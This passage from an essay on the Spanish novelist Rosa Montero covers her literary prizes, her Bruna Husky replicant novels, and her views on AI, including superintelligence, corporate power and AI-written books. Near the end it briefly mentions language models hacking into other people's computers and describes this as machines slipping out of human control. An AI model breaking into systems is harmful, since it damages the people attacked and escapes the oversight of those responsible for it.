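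BOE's *Orden ECD/789/2017, de 27 de julio* (2017) lists the jury. Two officials from the culture ministry's book department served as chair and deputy chair. The Spanish, Galician and Basque language academies and the Institute of Catalan Studies each proposed one member, as did the associations of university rectors, writers, literary critics and journalists, a centre for gender studies and the minister. The previous two winners, Carme Riera and Juan Eduardo Zúñiga, also served. The other members included the novelists Inma Chacón and Isabel-Clara Simó and the poet Guillermo Carnero, so Montero's fellow writers had considerable influence.

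According to the ministry's press note, quoted by the book website Quelibroleo, the jury praised her long career in novels, journalism and essays and her "brilliant literary attitudes" (probably a mistake for "aptitudes"). It also praised her for creating a personal universe that reflects her commitments, which people had described as "the ethics of hope". This phrase apparently comes from the subtitle of Javier Escudero's 2005 study of her fiction, which *Los mundos de Rosa Montero* includes in a survey of her critics. Montero said the prize brought her relief and helped cover her "hole of insecurity".

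English pages sometimes confuse this career prize with the Premio Nacional de Narrativa, which goes to a single book. Under BOE's *Resolución de 17 de mayo de 2017* (2017), the 2017 narrative prize was worth 20,000 euros and was for the best work published in 2016. Montero's *La carne* came out in 2016, but the winner was Fernando Aramburu's *Patria*, a novel about the years of violence in the Basque Country, according to La Nación's *Fernando Aramburu, Premio Nacional de Narrativa*. The 2017 juries for the two prizes had the same chair, deputy chair and non-voting secretary, but BOE's *Orden ECD/791/2017, de 28 de julio* (2017) shows that all the other members were different. The confusion is understandable because the juries for single books could also suggest up to three names for the career prize.

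Montero has since received the Spanish state's Gold Medal for Merit in Fine Arts, and France admitted her to one of its orders in 2024. In 2025 she won the award for Spanish-speaking authors at Liber, the Spanish publishing industry's trade fair. The list of literary prizes on her website ends in 2016 and includes none of these honours.

The state, the book trade and a large public clearly think highly of Montero. Their regard is good evidence of her standing, but a career prize doesn't show which of her books will last, and a trade award favours authors who sell. Some critics have held her popularity against her, dismissing her and other successful women, such as Almudena Grandes, as writers of "sub-literature". The charge is hard to judge without an argument about a particular book, and people rarely seem to make it against equally popular men. Scholars could settle more of this by reading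 the later novels closely, but Coppola complains that they still concentrate on the first two, including *Crónica del desamor*.

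## How she came to science fiction, and what she says about artificial intelligence

Montero's interest in science fiction predates her first Bruna Husky novel, *Lágrimas en la lluvia* ("Tears in the rain"). It came out in 2011, when she was sixty and had been publishing novels for thirty-two years. When Corroto asked whether the Bruna Husky books came from a passion for the future, Montero said no, and that her second novel had already been futuristic. She had read science fiction as an adolescent, and she thinks everybody now lives in the world of those books.

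In that second novel, *La función Delta* (1981), a sixty-year-old woman ill in hospital in 2010 writes about one week of her life in 1980. *Temblor* ("Tremor", 1990) moves further from the real world. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Montero, Rosa*, a mist is gradually devouring a dystopian society, and the heroine has to find its source before civilisation disappears. The same entry counts seven works of fantasy and science fiction by Montero, four of them from before 2011: *Temblor*; *El nido de los sueños* (1991), about a world that a girl imagines; *Bella y oscura* (1993); and *Historia del rey transparente*.

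The encyclopedia calls all four fantasy and uses "science fiction" only for the Husky series, which gives some support to the usual date of 2011. It leaves out *La función Delta*, perhaps by oversight, since the entry also gives two different birth years for Montero. If that novel's hospital in an imagined 2010 makes it science fiction, she started in 1981. In 2011 she built a whole future society for the first time, and she set several books in it.

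The detective story wasn't new to her either. In *La Primera Detective No Humana De La Literatura Española*, a set of slides based partly on an interview with Montero, Hesles finds the methods of crime fiction in three of her earlier novels, including *La hija del caníbal*.

According to Martín Rodrigo, in *Interview with Rosa Montero*, Husky began as Montero's avatar in Second Life, an online world where players walk about as invented people, and Montero started to imagine her on paper in 2007. That was two years before Pablo Lizcano died, so his death can't have inspired the character, though it may well have affected the finished novel, which has a great deal to do with mortality.

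### What she took from Blade Runner

The title *Lágrimas en la lluvia* comes from *Blade Runner*, Ridley Scott's 1982 film of a 1968 novel by the American writer Philip K. Dick. At the end, a dying replicant, an artificial human, says that his memories will be lost like tears in rain. Montero told Hesles that the film is already a modern myth, and that she took Dick's two most powerful ideas, a set date of death and implanted memories.

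Montero changed the idea of the short-lived android quite a lot. Dick's androids wear out after about four years because their makers can't get the cells to renew themselves. In Blade Runner, the manufacturer deliberately limits them to four years, and the replicants look for their maker to find out how long they have left and to ask for more. Montero's replicants live exactly ten years and know from the start when they will die, so Husky can only count down the time she has left.

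At one point in *Lágrimas en la lluvia*, the detective Bruna Husky has four years, three months and twenty-nine days left to live, so she has been alive for about five years and eight months. Hesles points out that crime novels often have a countdown, but usually to the solution of the case. Here it runs to the detective's death, whether or not she solves anything. He also asks whether anything could be more violent than knowing the day you will die.

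A professional "constructor of memories" writes each replicant a past, including feelings and sensations, and in *La furia de vivir* Cosculluela interprets this as a tribute to novelists. Montero distrusts all memory, and for her Husky's invented childhood is only an extreme version of ordinary memory.

The novel takes place in Madrid in 2109. Laboratories grow replicants from stem cells at high speed. Their legal name is "technohumans", but everyone else calls them replicants, or "reps", after an old film. Husky is a combat model who served in the militia and now has a detective's licence. She has to find out why replicants are suddenly going mad and dying, while somebody secretly rewrites the central archive to change the history of humanity.

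Montero has called this the most realistic of her novels. She explained to Hesles that she wanted a plausible world a hundred years from now, which requires the author to think about every single thing. She compared the work to building a puzzle. She said stories of marvels bore her because everything in them happens by magic. This is an odd complaint from the author of *Temblor*, especially now that she has been writing a fantasy trilogy.

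In January 2025 she gave Garcia Higueras (2025) a different reason for calling the Husky books realistic, which is that their world is like ours and no worse. She therefore doesn't accept that they are dystopias. This reason is independent of her earlier one about craft, since a carefully built world need not resemble ours. The earlier one is easier to accept, because a planet where people are manufactured with ten years to live sounds worse than this one, at least for the people manufactured. But she could answer that human lives are limited too, and that we just don't know when ours will end.

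Montero told Hesles that, of all her characters, Husky is the closest to her, though nothing about Husky is autobiographical. She recognises herself in Husky's rage at death and fierce desire to live, which she considers two aspects of the same feeling.

### The three sequels

In *El peso del corazón* (2015), published in English as *Weight of the Heart*, Husky follows a trail of international corruption that threatens the peace between Earth and Labari, an artificial world under a religious dictatorship. In *Los tiempos del odio* (2018), she searches for the missing police inspector Paul Lizard. Montero told Garcia Higueras that she had already written in that novel about powerful people who exploit the loneliness of adolescents and turn them into weapons. She was thinking of the young men behind the 2017 attack on the Rambla in Barcelona, some of them only seventeen or eighteen.

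*Animales difíciles* ("Difficult animals", 2025) closes the series and gives its heroine, Husky, a different body. According to Eva Cosculluela's review in Heraldo de Aragón, *El mundo de mañana* (2025), poison nearly killed Husky after almost seven years of life, and her memories went into a new replicant, which set her counter back to zero. She had been two metres tall and enormously strong. Now she is a calculation model, a small woman with a prodigious mind and a photographic memory. "Before, she was a panther and now she was a squirrel," Montero writes, and Husky hates the change.

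In 2111, a populist called Dong governs the United States of the Earth after a disguised coup. He doesn't believe in the union and wants the old borders back. In Madrid, somebody has bombed a warehouse of "flops", human brains wired to quantum computers, whose owners paid millions to have them preserved after death. A clandestine group, the *todistas*, claims the attack under the slogan "All or nobody". Husky investigates with Lizard, and they run up against Minerva, the technology and artificial intelligence company that dominates the world.

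The bombers' slogan is a good one because it gives an old injustice a new form. The rich have always had to die like everyone else, but in *Animales difíciles* they can pay to avoid it. Husky has just benefited from an exception herself, since an experimental treatment gives her a second body.

Accounts differ on how much of the novel is about artificial intelligence. Montero says it deals especially with AI. In Heraldo de Aragón, Cosculluela calls the unstoppable advance of technology and AI the core theme, but her longer review, *La furia de vivir*, gives the core themes as identity, the passage of time, the decay of the body and death, with AI among the other subjects that come up in a fast plot. She also reads Husky's change of body there as a metaphor for ageing, in which people gain wisdom and lose strength and speed. This seems the better account of the book. The company is Husky's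 enemy, but her new body causes her problems throughout, and ageing is a fitting subject for a novelist in her seventies.

Montero described *Animales difíciles* as the darkest and most political of the four, and its ending as one of her most luminous. She was sorry to say goodbye to Husky, and told Garcia Higueras that she may bring her back in short stories if she misses her too much.

### Does the genre matter?

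Montero told Corroto that she doesn't believe in genres. She finds it absurd to put a novel in a little frame and says she writes every book with the same literary ambition and care. She sees science fiction as a very powerful metaphorical tool for talking about human beings. She told Hesles that her books tend to stand in slippery places and that she is comfortable there because life is so mixed and broken.

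Hesles nevertheless classified *Lágrimas en la lluvia* as a science fiction crime novel. He compared Husky with Raymond Chandler's account of what a fictional detective should be, in the essay *The Simple Art of Murder*, and applied Manuel Quinto's typology of crime fiction. Cosculluela instead praises Montero for setting aside genre labels, though she also places the series in the tradition of Ursula K. Le Guin, Arthur C. Clarke and Ray Bradbury. SF Encyclopedia describes the series as an obvious homage to *Blade Runner*.

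Montero's own remarks are the best argument against her here. If science fiction forces her to be rigorous and tales of marvels do not, then the choice of genre changes how she works. She also told Hesles that crime fiction descends from the Spanish picaresque, the old novels about rogues and low life, but that the fantastic is far from Spain's cultural tradition. She plainly finds genres useful. She probably rejects the idea that science fiction is a lesser kind of book, and she is right about that.

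Hesles and Cosculluela are both admirers, and Montero's website carries the slides and both reviews, where an author is unlikely to post bad ones. Their praise doesn't settle how much the series adds to Dick's work. The known date of death seems to be its best addition, because it turns a secret that drove the film's plot into a condition of daily life.

### "We will be the ants"

Montero explained her fears about artificial intelligence most fully in the interview with Garcia Higueras, which the news site elDiario.es published on 14 January 2025, when *Animales difíciles* was new. She granted that AI does a lot of good, for example in medicine. Job losses worry her least, because new jobs appeared after the Industrial Revolution and she expects that to happen again.

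Manipulation worries her far more. She thinks AI influences people's minds and changes their relation to reality. As evidence, she cited a recent study in which, she said, 300,000 speakers around the world had used words taken from ChatGPT without noticing. She may have meant a 2024 analysis by Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, who looked at about 280,000 recorded academic talks and found a rise in words that ChatGPT uses often. If so, the number refers to talks, and picking up a word like "delve" is a much smaller change than the one she describes.

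She also fears that somebody could alter or delete data and leave no trace of what was true. This crime takes place in the archive in *Lágrimas en la lluvia*, published fourteen years earlier, so at least part of her worry is older than the chatbots. She wants laws, and she supports the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, who is campaigning for a declaration of the rights of the mind.

Her greatest fear is superintelligence, an AI that surpasses human beings in nearly all mental tasks. She says companies are racing to build one because the winner would own the world, and that the excitement of discovery makes scientists forget the consequences. The result would be something inhuman that nobody understands or can control. She compares people facing it to ants, which cannot make humans respect an anthill, and doesn't imagine it as an evil mastermind out of a film.

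The comparison shows well that a superintelligence could destroy people without hating them. It is weaker on control, because ants did not design, train or test human beings before releasing them. Experts disagree mainly about whether that advantage would be enough, and Montero simply says it would not. She accurately cites Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, as thinking that a superior intelligence could end humanity. In December 2024, Hinton put the chance of human extinction from AI within thirty years at 10 to 20%, which means he still thought survival much more likely.

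Montero has since repeated the warning. In July 2025, when she was presenting the novel at the Semana Negra, a crime fiction festival in Gijón, the newspaper Ara reported her statement that AI "could wipe out humanity". In an interview with Infobae in Mexico City in November 2026, she said that Homo sapiens has been on the planet for 300,000 years and in the last eighty has put itself at risk of extinction three times by misusing technology, with atomic bombs, global warming and artificial intelligence. "If we insist, we'll manage it," she added. But she still wants to believe that people can do the impossible when they have to.

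Her figure of eighty years is right, since it goes back to 1945, when the first atomic bombs were used. The three dangers are less alike than they sound in her list. Atomic bombs exist, and two have destroyed cities. The planet is measurably warmer, although scientists seldom predict that warming alone will kill everyone. A superintelligence that nobody can control would be worse than either, but it is still a forecast.

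### Who holds the power

At a book fair in San José, Uruguay, in September 2026, Montero talked more about who owns artificial intelligence than about the technology itself. She told Diego Sebastián Maga, of the local paper Primera Hora, that AI frightens her because it is making people lose all control over their lives. In her view, five technology companies are taking over communications, defence, health, education and transport from every Western government. She called the companies fascist.

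Some of this has a basis. Palantir, the software company Peter Thiel co-founded, works for the American military and England's National Health Service. But selling software to a health service is not the same as taking it over, and "every Western government" is much too broad.

Montero also attributed to Thiel the statement that democracy must be destroyed because it no longer works. His best-known words on the subject are milder. In a 2009 essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He then looked for ways to escape politics altogether, on the internet, in outer space and at sea. He did not call for democracy's destruction in that essay, so Montero's version is at best a hostile paraphrase.

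Montero was more accurate about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to her, he had just said he was about to bring out superintelligence, which could finish people off at any moment. Altman wrote in June 2025 that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. That is a weaker claim, but he may have gone further since, and the ambition she describes is real. Her own timetable has also changed, as in January 2025 she seemed to place superintelligence about fifty years away.

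Her two main fears don't fit together perfectly. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it hardly matters who owns it. Yet she asked Garcia Higueras to imagine one with Elon Musk's prejudices, which assumes that the owner's views would still count. The fears make more sense as stages: a few companies first gain power over everyone else, then lose it to the superintelligence they have built.

The concern about power is the older of the two. When she discussed *Lágrimas en la lluvia* with Hesles, she said that democracy works because it is pessimistic about human beings. It is built on the knowledge that they want absolute and permanent power, and it includes defences against them. An obvious gap in those defences is that they do not cover a company that does not answer to voters.

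In *La inteligencia artificial*, an essay published in Letras Libres on 24 November, López Blanco (2026) argues that the risks of AI come from the judgement of the people who design, launch and manage the machines, not from any supposed will of the machines themselves. He concludes that governments should regulate people and leave the algorithms alone. Montero could agree in part, since she too blames human misuse, particularly greed. But her example of the ants requires only a machine that is very capable and indifferent, not one with a will of its own. Rules for the makers of such a machine would help only if they applied before anyone built it.

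In Agencia SINC's *Distracción, ‘marketing’ y cero responsabilidades*, three Spanish AI experts call talk of AI causing extinction a smokescreen for real and immediate problems. They want people to call recent hacks by language models cybercrimes and to hold the developers legally responsible. An earlier essay in Letras Libres (2024) advised readers to worry about two of Montero's three risks, climate change and nuclear weapons, or even about a meteorite, but not about AI.

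The experts are right that a company should answer for what its models do today, but accepting this doesn't mean dismissing the larger danger. A model that breaks into other people's computers is a legal problem and also a small example of machines getting out of human control. Montero's case would be stronger if she used examples like that. She made these remarks in conversation, mostly while promoting a novel, and they are forceful but imprecise, as talk often is.

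### Books by machines

Montero said in San José that AI will disrupt writing, but that this isn't what scares her. In November 2026 she told Gabriel Ruiz Ortega, of the Peruvian newspaper La República, that AI would very soon be writing like Shakespeare, and probably much better than all of us. She said she would still want books by humans, because she is human and getting old, but that other people would want books by AI.

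The Spanish novelist and physicist Agustín Fernández Mallo expects less of AI, and thinks it will neither destroy us nor solve everything. Santamarina (2026) interviewed him about his own book on the subject in *Agustín Fernández Mallo*.

Montero's prediction is hard to reconcile with her theory that novels come from the unconscious, as dreams do. A program that wrote like Shakespeare would presumably do it without dreaming. She could reply that there is more than one way to write a great book, but then the unconscious would explain how she writes, not what makes the writing good. Her reason for staying with human authors doesn't depend on quality, because she wants to know that there was somebody behind the book.
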